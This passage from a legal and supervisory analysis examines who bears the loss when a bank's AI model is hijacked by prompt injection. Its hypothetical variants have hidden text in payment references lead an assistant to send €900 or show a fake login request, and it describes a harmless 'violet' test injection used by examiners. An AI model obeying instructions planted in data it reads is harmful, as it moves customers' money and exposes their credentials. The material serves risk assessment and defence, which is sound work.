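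In *ZG v Beobank SA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this reasoning. A Belgian cardholder disputed payments of €991 and €993, and his bank could not tell him who had received the money. The Court held that this failure could not by itself oblige the bank to refund him. The national court first had to decide whether he had authorised the payments. But the bank did have to give him information that identified the recipient. The same duty would help the customers in variants A and B sue whoever received their money.

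Both judgments interpret the 2007 directive. PSD2 has the same structure, so the reasoning very probably still applies.

In *Chambre commerciale — 15 janvier 2025* (2025), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that a grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss, however poor the bank's monitoring was. Thieves had taken about €498,000 from two French companies in six transfers. The Paris appeal court found the companies grossly negligent but made the bank pay half the unrecovered loss, because the bank had overlooked roughly a hundred failed login attempts and an official warning about a spam campaign. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision. A grossly negligent customer in variant B therefore could not split the €4,000 by arguing that the bank should have blocked the fake link. They could use that argument only to show that their negligence was not gross.

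Several kinds of loss remain open to other claims:

- further losses caused by an unauthorised payment, such as a landlord's €40 charge when the rent bounces
- payments that the customer authorised, as in variant C
- harm from leaked personal data
- losses of people who are not the bank's payment customers

Countries differ on whether customers can recover losses beyond the payment itself, such as the €40. Article 73 of PSD2 leaves "further financial compensation" to the law that governs the customer's contract. Belgian law, as quoted in the *Beobank* judgment, requires the bank to cover other financial consequences too, including the cost of establishing the damage. French law appears to give customers less. BCLP's *Unauthorised transactions* (2024), a law firm's commentary, reads a Cour de cassation ruling of March 2024 as barring damages on any other basis, whether in addition to the refund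 or instead of it. Such a bar is hard to reconcile with Article 73 when the loss is something other than the payment itself.

### Contract claims in France and Germany

In variant C, many courts would treat the €4,000 transfer as authorised, so the special regime does not bar compensation claims outside payment law. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre commerciale — 12 juin 2025* (2025) confirms this for France. An employee of the firm that managed a company's accounts had ordered 11 transfers after a fraudster posed as a senior executive. The court held that the bank could be liable for breaching its duty of vigilance, even though the payments were authorised.

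The bank's duty to alert its customer is narrow. An October 2025 ruling, quoted by the French law professor Piédelièvre (2026), limits it to apparent anomalies that a normally diligent professional would detect. The Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, gives as examples an abnormal amount, an abnormal frequency and an unusual destination country. A single transfer of €4,000 to a domestic account may show none of these. The customer would then have to persuade the court that the bank should also have looked at the chat with its AI assistant.

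The claim can also fail if the bank confirmed the payment with someone entitled to order payments. In the June 2025 case, the Cour de cassation sent the dispute back because the lower court had not considered whether the bank had done enough by getting such confirmation. A telephone call to the customer in variant C might therefore protect the bank, but a confirmation request written by the hijacked assistant should not.

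Under German law, the customer can argue more directly that the bank's software gave dangerous advice. A bank must take reasonable care of its customers' assets when it performs a contract. If the customer proves a breach of that duty and a resulting loss, section 280 of the Civil Code presumes fault unless the bank shows that it was not responsible. Records of injection tests and blocked links would help the bank show this. The court can reduce the award if the customer was also careless. A reduction of a quarter would leave the customer with €3,000.

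German law also treats unauthorised payments differently. Section 675z of the German Civil Code makes the refund rules exhaustive for the claims they regulate. It also lets a bank cap its liability at €12,500 for some other losses from badly executed payment orders, unless the bank acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

### Leaked data and the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone harmed by an infringement a right to compensation for financial and non-material damage. The customer must prove the infringement, the damage and the link between them. The bank avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

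A successful attack by outsiders does not by itself establish an infringement, but the organisation has to prove that its security was adequate. The Court of Justice ruled this in December 2023, in a case about the theft of millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It also held that a well-founded fear that criminals may misuse the data can count as damage. A month later it added that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough.

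Two later judgments involved financial firms. In 2024, the Court held that customers of the German investment app Scalable Capital could receive compensation after unknown persons copied their data, even if nobody had yet used it to impersonate them. In September 2025, it rejected the position of another German firm, Quirin Privatbank, which had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. Annoyance or fear can be compensated if the person proves it, and the amount does not depend on how serious the firm's fault was.

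Awards are usually small. In a November 2024 case about data collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that loss of control over data is damage in itself and suggested awarding about €100. At that rate, the 40 victims in variant B, whose accounts the thieves entered, would receive €4,000 in total. If the hidden text had also leaked the account details of all 1,200 customers who saw the fake request, the total would be €120,000.

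A grossly negligent customer might also claim the stolen €4,000 as financial damage under Article 82 of the GDPR, arguing that the bank's weak data security made the theft possible. The *CRCAM* and *Beobank* judgments do not settle this, because they restrict national law and the GDPR is an EU regulation. A bank would reply that the claim upsets PSD2's allocation of losses. In any case, the customer would have to show that the bank's mishandling of personal data, and not only the fake page, caused the theft.

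### Why product liability rarely covers stolen money

In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A bank that develops an assistant and puts it into service can be its manufacturer, and the model provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

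The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December, so an assistant launched on 9 December is covered. One that was already running stays under the older rules unless a later change is so substantial that it counts as a new product. It is disputed whether software is a product under those older rules.

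Several provisions would help victims of prompt injection. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. They can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer is no less liable if a criminal exploited the defect.

However, most fraud losses fall outside the list of compensable damage. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, pure economic loss and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to a thing, which describes the €900 in variant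 A. The thief's transfer reduces what the bank owes the customer, but it does not damage any object. It also does not corrupt data in any ordinary sense, because the account record correctly shows that the money has gone.

A claim could succeed in less typical cases. If hidden text caused an assistant to delete a customer's stored documents, the customer could claim the cost of restoring private files. The final text is narrower on this point than the Commission's 2022 proposal. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the proposal excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes, so files used for both work and private life would have qualified. A customer who developed diagnosed depression after losing their savings could also claim for treatment and lost earnings, but would have to prove that the defect caused the illness.

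### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year and promised only to consider whether another approach was needed.

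Supporters thought victims needed this help. Before the withdrawal, *The EU Regulatory approach(es) to AI liability* (Montagnani, Najjar and Davola, 2024) argued that the opacity, autonomy and unpredictability of AI systems strain traditional ideas of causation and duty of care, and that failures in financial markets could do especially wide harm. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, said that abandoning it would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Opponents saw little need for the proposal alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for Parliament's consumer protection committee, called it premature and unnecessary.

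The gap is modest for bank customers. The proposal covered claims outside contract, but customers have a contract with the bank, and German law already presumes the bank's fault. The proposal's disclosure rules would not have applied to an assistant that only answers questions or makes payments, because it is not high-risk. For such systems, a court could have presumed causation only if it considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

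The proposal would have mattered more in a claim against the model provider, with which the customer has no contract. German tort law seldom compensates pure economic loss caused by negligence, and a presumption of causation would not have changed that. French law, however, lets an outsider claim for loss caused by a breach of someone else's contract. But in July 2024 the Cour de cassation held that the outsider is bound by that contract's limits on liability. A French customer who sued the model provider could therefore be subject to the same liability cap as the bank.

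| Claim | Is fault required? | Damage covered | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, Germany | Yes, but the law presumes it | Financial loss outside the refund rules | Breach of duty and resulting loss |
| Duty of vigilance, France | Yes | Loss from authorised payments | An apparent anomaly that the bank failed to check, and resulting loss |
| GDPR, Article 82 | Yes, but the law presumes it | Financial and non-material damage | Infringement, damage and causal link |
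| New Product Liability Directive | No | Injury, property damage, loss of private data | Defect, damage and causal link, with some presumptions |
| Tort claim against the model provider, Germany | Yes | Seldom pure economic loss | Fault, a protected interest, damage and causal link |

### Collective actions

Few people would sue for €100, so Directive (EU) 2020/1828 requires every Member State to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers. It covers infringements of many EU laws, including PSD2 and the GDPR. Member States decide whether consumers must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in.

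In Germany the organisation must plausibly show that at least 50 consumers may be affected. The 40 victims in variant B would be too few, but 1,200 customers with leaked data would be enough. The claims must also be similar in kind. Data claims may meet this condition more easily than disputes about gross negligence, which depend on what each customer saw and typed.

### Does PSD2 give the bank a claim against the model provider?

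If a bank has to refund an unauthorised payment for reasons attributable to another payment firm or an "intermediary", Article 92 of PSD2 requires that company to compensate the bank. The directive does not define an intermediary. A recital of the 2007 directive, quoted in the *Beobank* judgment, describes intermediary institutions as usually neutral bodies, such as central banks or clearing houses, that transfer money between the sending and receiving banks.

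A model provider transfers no money, so it is very probably not an intermediary. The same is true of an integrator, the software company that builds the assistant around the model. PSD2 generally excludes companies that give payment firms technical support without ever holding the funds.

Article 82 of the GDPR offers a narrower route. If the model provider processed personal data for the bank and shares responsibility for a leak, a bank that has paid full compensation can claim back the provider's share. This covers compensation for data protection infringements but not payment refunds, so the bank has to rely on its contract to recover the €160,000 in variant B.

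### A loss of €160,000 and a cap of €60,000

Suppose the bank has refunded €4,000 to each of 40 customers, €160,000 in total, and recovered nothing from the thieves. It pays its model provider €5,000 a month, and the contract caps the provider's total liability at 12 months' fees, or €60,000. Even if the provider was entirely to blame, the bank bears the remaining €100,000.

The bank's own design will usually have contributed to the loss. The results below assume that a court reduces the claim for this before applying the cap.

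| Provider's share of responsibility | Claim before the cap | The bank recovers | The bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €160,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| 50% | €80,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| 25% | €40,000 | €40,000 | €120,000 |
| Any, if the contract excludes this type of loss | €0 | €0 | €160,000 |

The cap limits the bank's recovery only if the provider's share exceeds 37.5%. A clause that applied the cap before the reduction would be worse for the bank, which would recover only €30,000 if responsibility were equal.

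Other wording can matter as much as the amount of the cap. A cap set at "fees paid in the 12 months before the event" would come to only €20,000 if the contract was four months old. An earlier claim in the same year may already have used up part of the cap. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" losses, and the provider will argue that refunds to the bank's customers are indirect. The bank should have the contract list refunds required by payment law as direct losses.

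An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, often without proof of fault. The indemnities that AI companies advertise mainly concern copyright claims and would not cover theft. Even a broader indemnity may fail if it requires the provider's consent before the bank settles a claim, because the refund deadline in payment law leaves no time to obtain that consent. The indemnity should therefore cover refunds required by law without prior consent.

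National law sometimes overrides a contractual cap on liability. Under German law, a supplier's standard terms generally cannot limit its liability for gross negligence, or reduce its liability for breach of an essential duty below the typical and foreseeable loss, even when the customer is a business. If the clause is invalid, the supplier's liability is unlimited. A cap that the parties genuinely negotiated is harder to challenge. Under French law, a clause has no effect if it deprives the supplier's essential obligation of its substance. These protections are of little use if the contract validly chooses the law of a country that enforces such caps.

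Providers have a fair argument for liability caps, because a company that earns €60,000 a year from a bank does not control how many strangers' messages the bank sends to the model or what the model's tools can do. If all 1,200 customers had lost €4,000 each, the total would have been €4.8 million, or 80 years of fees. A workable compromise is a higher cap for security failures within the provider's control, such as an unannounced model change. A cap of five times the annual fees, or €300,000, would cover the whole loss in variant B.

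### Proving that the model caused the loss

The bank has to show that the provider breached the contract before any liability cap matters. Standard terms often disclaim the accuracy of the model's answers, and the provider can point out that prompt injection is a publicly known weakness. In variant A, the bank has almost no case, because its own software sent €900 without authentication. In variant B, the provider will say that the bank chose to include strangers' text and to display outside links.

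The bank's claim against the provider is strongest when an unannounced change made the model easier to manipulate. Suppose the bank replays the saved context 1,000 times on each version, and the version it approved produces the fake login request 5 times while the new one produces it 150 times. In this hypothetical example, about 97% of the new version's fake requests would not have appeared without the change. The bank can run this comparison only if the provider has kept the old version available.

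Even then, the provider can reply that a simple link filter would have stopped all 150. Both causes would have contributed to the loss, so a court would probably divide it between the bank and the provider. The bank would bear a smaller share if test results from before the attack showed that it had checked for this kind of message and that the approved version seldom produced it.

A bank that uses an integrator has another possible defendant, but one that may also deny liability. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, warns that each company in the chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, with each contract placing responsibility on another company. It recommends that contracts allocate losses and recovery costs, and specify who tests model changes and who keeps the record of decisions. The integrator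 is often a more promising defendant than the model provider, because it decided how to assemble the context and which links to allow. But a small software company may be unable to pay even a justified claim, so the bank should check the integrator's insurance before signing.

### Reading a guarantee against prompt injection

Some suppliers now promise that this kind of loss cannot happen. FF News' *Glia Launches Industry-First Contractual Guarantee Against AI Hallucinations and Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Glia, which supplies more than 700 banks and credit unions, guarantees "zero impact" from prompt injection on its platform. The article, which is largely the company's own announcement, gives no independent test results and does not state what Glia would pay if an attack succeeded.

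The technical idea behind the promise is sensible. Glia uses language models to work out what a customer wants, but takes the answers from approved material instead of having the model write them during the conversation. That should make the fake login request in variant B much harder to produce. The design does not clearly rule out attacks that make the software misunderstand a request and choose the wrong approved answer, or the wrong action if the assistant has tools. Glia's chief strategy officer calls harmful effects "actually impossible", but a bank should test that claim before relying on it.

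A bank should look for these points in the contract:

- whether "impact" includes stolen money and refunds, or only unapproved text on the screen
- whether the guarantee covers the bank's own systems and tools connected to the platform
- who decides whether an attack was a prompt injection, and from which logs
- whether the remedy is compensation, a fee credit or a right to leave
- whether the general liability cap applies

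If the guarantee falls under a cap like the one in the example, "zero impact" means a promise to pay at most €60,000. Sales claims outside the contract can still matter, but proving them takes a lawsuit. Montagnani and colleagues describe an investor, VWM, that lost about $22 million in an account traded on an AI system's signals. When the manager, Tyndaris, sued for unpaid fees, VWM counterclaimed that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the system could do. The parties settled, so no court decided how much such claims are worth.

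### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contract leaves with the bank. A cyber policy typically pays for investigation, notices to customers and claims over leaked data, while stolen money more often falls under a crime policy. Variant B may not clearly fall under either, because the crime insurer may say that customers gave away their own credentials, and the cyber insurer may say that the loss is a theft. Variant C raises a further problem if the policy has a low limit for losses caused by deception, or excludes refunds that the bank was not legally obliged to make. The bank should ask its insurers in writing whether they cover the three variants before the assistant goes live.

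A bank should also check its insurance policies for exclusions that mention AI. Verisk, an American company that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which would seldom cover a bank's payment losses, but insurers can write similar terms into other policies.

Insurance affects who keeps the money recovered from the model provider. Suppose the bank's policy covers the €160,000 with a deductible of €50,000, so the insurer pays €110,000. The insurer then normally takes over the bank's claim against the provider, up to the amount it paid. German insurance law gives the bank priority for its uncovered loss unless the policy provides otherwise. If the provider pays the full €60,000, the bank therefore receives €50,000, which covers the rest of its loss, and the insurer keeps the remaining €10,000.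 A bank that waived its claims against the provider without telling the insurer could lose part of its cover.

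## How supervisors check and sanction banks

Insurance can help a bank pay refunds, but many countries restrict insurance against regulatory fines. Supervisors can act before any customer loses money. They can order the bank to switch off the assistant, which may cost it more than a fine.

### Which authority examines what

The ECB directly supervises about 110 "significant" banking groups, most with more than €30 billion in assets. For each group, it forms a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national supervisory staff. National authorities supervise the other banks. DORA follows the same division, so the ECB checks whether a significant bank has tested its AI assistant and limited the assistant's access to accounts.

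Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, which gives the ECB its supervisory powers, leaves payment services and consumer protection to national authorities, even for the largest banks. The ECB can therefore criticise a payment tool's poor security, but a national authority enforces the rules on authentication and refunds. Data protection authorities examine how the bank uses and protects the account data that the AI assistant reads.

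Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the national financial supervisor is normally also the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that banks use in direct connection with financial services. A Member State can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. A supervisor that already knows the bank will therefore usually oversee a loan assistant. Article 74 has no such rule for assistants that only answer questions or make payments, so a general technology regulator may check whether customers are told that they are talking to a machine.

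### Two banks in Frankfurt

In Germany, for example, BaFin and the central bank, the Bundesbank, supervise smaller banks together. The Bundesbank does much of the routine monitoring, and BaFin takes the formal decisions. The table compares a large and a small bank in Frankfurt that run the same assistant.

| Question | Large bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank secure and test the assistant under DORA? | ECB, with BaFin and Bundesbank staff in its team | BaFin and Bundesbank |
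| Who receives the report of a major incident? | BaFin, which forwards it to the ECB | BaFin |
| Did the bank authenticate payments and refund customers? | BaFin | BaFin |
| Did the bank protect personal data? | Data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse | The same |
| Did the assistant mislead customers? | BaFin, if the practice harms many consumers; civil courts, if a consumer association sues | The same |
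| Does the loan assistant comply with the AI Act? | BaFin, under the government's 2026 bill | The same |

The government's bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the general authority for the AI Act.

The supervisors' roles overlap most after an attack. In variant A, where the assistant sent €900 without authentication, the large bank would have to explain the missing authentication to the ECB as a security weakness and to BaFin as a breach of payment law. In variant B, where the login request was fake, the Hessian commissioner would also ask how the thieves obtained account data.

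A bank that deals with each authority through a different department may contradict itself. Its payments lawyers might argue that the fake page was so obvious that customers were grossly negligent, while its data protection officer argues that the attack was too sophisticated to prevent. If the authorities compared files, each argument could weaken the other. The bank avoids this if its departments agree on one account of the facts, based on the saved logs.

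### What the ECB has examined so far

The ECB has published more about AI that banks use internally than about assistants for customers. In 2025 it held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that about half had introduced policies or committees specifically for AI. None let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, and most used tools that help explain a model's results. But a few banks did not seem to fully understand how some of their models reached their results, and only a few applied data management standards effectively. Singh and colleagues also thought risk control and internal audit might need to improve their oversight of AI.

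They warn against generalising from such a small sample. The findings are also a poor guide to customer assistants. The banks had generally developed the models themselves, often using decision trees, and members of the public do not converse with credit-scoring models. Freezing a model after deployment prevents unnoticed changes but does not stop prompt injection, which does not require the model to change.

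Supervisors have since turned their attention to generative AI. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* include workshops on it with selected banks and cooperation with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Of the banks the ECB supervises, 85% now use generative AI, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November.

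In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, named customer support as one of the main areas where banks use generative AI. His chief criticism was that banks often split responsibility for AI among IT, data scientists, business departments and control functions without making clear who is accountable. This could easily happen with an AI assistant if, for example, the customer service department wants it to answer more questions, the IT department runs it, and the fraud team learns of a new payment tool only after launch.

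Machado also argued that a bank cannot truly control a model unless it can explain the model's behaviour in terms meaningful for decisions. A strict reading would rule out large language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain why one wording works as an attack and another fails. But because the explanation need only be meaningful for decisions, the argument can also be read more practically, as requiring the bank to explain what text reaches the model, what the surrounding software permits, and why a manipulated answer cannot move money by itself.

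Technology and operational risk receive the worst average scores in the ECB's yearly assessment of banks. The ECB has also found that changes to systems are often the main cause of unplanned outages. It therefore planned a review of how banks manage such changes. An assistant whose instructions change every week would be an obvious system to examine in that review.

The ECB published its next programme, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), on 19 November. In its announcement, the ECB describes the focus as banks' financial and operational resilience (ECB, 2026).

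### Attacks on banks and attacks through assistants

In mid-2026 supervisors became more concerned about criminals who use AI to break into banks. On 7 July Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of all significant banks, explaining that new models can find software flaws and write working attack code much faster than before (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October that focused, in the short term, on repairing flaws faster, detecting attacks better and checking suppliers. She also told banks to resolve open findings from earlier inspections without delay. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk by five months. In November it was assessing the plans and intended to share good practices.

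The letter covers only part of the danger described here. It calls for faster repair of ordinary software flaws, like the one Positive Security exploited in how a bank's app displayed text, which the bank fixed the same afternoon. The attack on Bunq's assistant did not use such a flaw, and no software update makes a language model reliably ignore instructions in a payment reference.

The ECB had good reason to deal with break-ins first, because a break-in could disable an entire bank, while both published attacks on assistants in 2026 were tests without victims. But in the letter the ECB also asks banks to prioritise systems exposed to the internet, which include customer assistants. A bank that left its assistant out of the action plan should be ready to explain why.

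Smaller banks did not receive the ECB's letter, but the law firm A&O Shearman expects BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands of them (*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which are the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA, followed on 31 July with a joint statement on frontier models, the most capable AI models available. *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) encourages financial firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage technology risk. According to GRC Report's *EU Financial Regulators Warn Frontier AI Is Compressing the Time*, the statement creates no new rules but explains how supervisors expect firms to apply DORA and the AI Act. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the agencies want supervisors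 and firms to use the statement as a basis for discussion. A bank may therefore still have to answer questions about it.

| Document | Legal weight | Relevance to a manipulated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ECB priorities, 2026-28 | A work plan for supervisors; the DORA duties it mentions are binding | A general warning that banks may create critical vulnerabilities if they underestimate AI's security risks before deployment |
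| Singh and colleagues, November 2025 | Observations, with no new duties | None; covers credit scoring and fraud detection |
| Machado, February 2026 | Expectations, partly based on EBA guidelines on governance | Covers customer support, but not manipulation by outsiders |
| Buch, July 2026 | Expectations with a deadline, based on binding DORA duties | Covers attacks on the bank's systems; its advice on access limits and logging also helps with assistants |
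| ESAs, July 2026 | Encouragement; existing duties remain binding | Concerned with AI tools that find and exploit vulnerabilities |

As with BaFin's guidance, a bank that departs from one of these expectations should record the reason at the time, because an explanation written after an inspection begins is less convincing.

### What an examiner would ask about the assistant

At the start of the yearly cycle, ECB supervisors tell each bank which reviews they plan. Thematic reviews compare most banks on one subject, targeted reviews cover fewer banks in more detail, and "deep dives" examine a concern specific to one bank. In an on-site inspection, a team works at the bank's premises within a fixed scope and period. Supervisors give riskier banks more attention. Under DORA, they can demand any document or data they consider relevant, including an AI assistant's logs and test results.

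The questions below follow from DORA and from the expectations Machado described.

| Question | Convincing evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch the assistant off tonight? | A named person, a deputy and the result of the last practice run | "IT runs it, but customer service owns it" |
| Who challenged the launch? | A risk assessment by people outside the project, with their objections and the response | Minutes of a meeting attended only by the developers |
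| Which text from strangers reaches the model? | A list of data fields and who can write to each | "It only reads our own database" |
| How often do attacks succeed? | Results for many wordings, with repeated attempts on the current version | "Our filter blocks prompt injection" |
| What happens when the model obeys an attacker? | A demonstration in which the software refuses a malicious payment order | "We instructed the model never to do that" |
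| What did this customer see last Tuesday? | The retrieved data, the answer and the screen as the app displayed it | A transcript without the retrieved data |
| What changed last month? | Changes by the bank and the model provider, each with new test results | "The vendor handles updates" |
| Can the bank manage without the provider? | Results of a test with a second model or with the assistant off | A termination clause |
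| What does the board know? | Reports on attacks, losses and accepted risks | Figures on usage and customer satisfaction |

The answer about the bank's own database sounds reasonable but overlooks the payment references stored there.

An examiner can also check some of the bank's answers with an experiment. The bank sends one cent to a test account, with a payment reference asking the assistant to end its reply with the word "violet". Someone then asks the assistant for recent transactions. If the reply ends with "violet", the assistant has followed an instruction that any outside payer could have written. This result alone doesn't prove a breach of DORA, since no defence is complete, but the bank should already have known of this risk and be able to show which control would stop a harmful instruction.

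### From a finding to an order

Most inspections lead first to findings. The ECB judges how serious each finding is and asks the bank to correct it by a date the two discuss. If the bank falls behind, the ECB may take binding measures and then use its enforcement and sanctioning powers.

Suppose inspectors find that the assistant's payment tool has no separate confirmation screen. The bank promises to add one within three months but does not. Under Article 16 of Regulation 1024/2013, the ECB can order the bank to reduce the risk in its products and systems, or restrict part of its business. Here it would make sense to order the bank to disable the payment tool until the screen works, which would protect customers at once and leave the rest of the assistant running.

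If the bank ignores the order, the ECB can charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A bank with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion could owe up to €500,000 a day. Actual sums can be much smaller, as in 2025, when the ECB charged the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 in total for being 65 days late with a requirement on climate risk.

The ECB can also require a bank to hold more capital, meaning funds from shareholders and certain long-term investors that can absorb losses. For a bank with €50 billion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), an extra 0.25 percentage points would come to €125 million. Unlike a fine, this money stays in the bank, but the bank can't pay it out as dividends. Supervisors set the requirement for the bank's risks as a whole, so one faulty assistant would seldom change it. They would be more likely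 to raise it if the assistant's faults revealed poor control over access, changes and suppliers across the bank.

### Fines in practice

DORA requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties but sets no maximum fine for banks, so the amounts depend on national law. Authorities must also be able to penalise the board members and other individuals responsible, subject to national law. In deciding on a penalty, they consider factors such as the seriousness and duration of the breach, the bank's intent or negligence, losses to others, and the bank's cooperation. Prompt refunds and complete logs should therefore help a bank after variant B, even if its security was inadequate.

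The ECB can itself fine a significant bank for breaching directly applicable EU law. The maximum is 10% of yearly turnover or twice the profit gained or loss avoided. DORA is directly applicable, so this power probably covers it. In 2022 the ECB fined Abanca €3.1 million for failing to report a 2019 cyberattack on time. The case predates DORA, but it shows that a bank can face a large fine for late reporting alone.

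Under the GDPR, breaches of the rules on security and notification carry a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles of data protection, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. Confidentiality is one of those principles, so an authority may be able to apply the higher limit to a leak. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the two limits are €40 million and €80 million.

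Two fines on banks show how these rules might apply to an assistant, although neither case involved one:

- In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined UniCredit €2.8 million over a 2018 attack on its mobile banking portal that exposed data on about 778,000 current and former customers. It also fined a technology supplier, NTT Data Italia, €800,000, partly for telling the bank about the breach too late.
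- In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit rating. A loan assistant that gave rejected applicants only a stock reply would create the same risk.

The UniCredit fine was far below the legal maximum and comes to less than €4 per person. At that rate, a fine for the 1,200 customers who saw the fake request in variant B would be less than €4,800, and the bank could easily spend more than that on investigating the attack and rebuilding the assistant.

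The bank can already face fines under the AI Act if it fails to disclose that the assistant is a machine. From December 2027, it can also face fines for breaching the high-risk duties that apply to the loan assistant. The market surveillance authority can also demand corrections to a high-risk system or have it withdrawn.

More than one authority may seek to penalise the bank for the same attack. EU law generally forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, but in 2022 the Court of Justice allowed exceptions in a case about the Belgian postal company bpost. Two authorities may act on the same facts if clear rules make this foreseeable, the rules pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties match the seriousness of the offence. A data protection fine for the leak in variant B would not necessarily prevent a DORA penalty for weak security, but the bank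 could insist that the second authority take the first fine into account.
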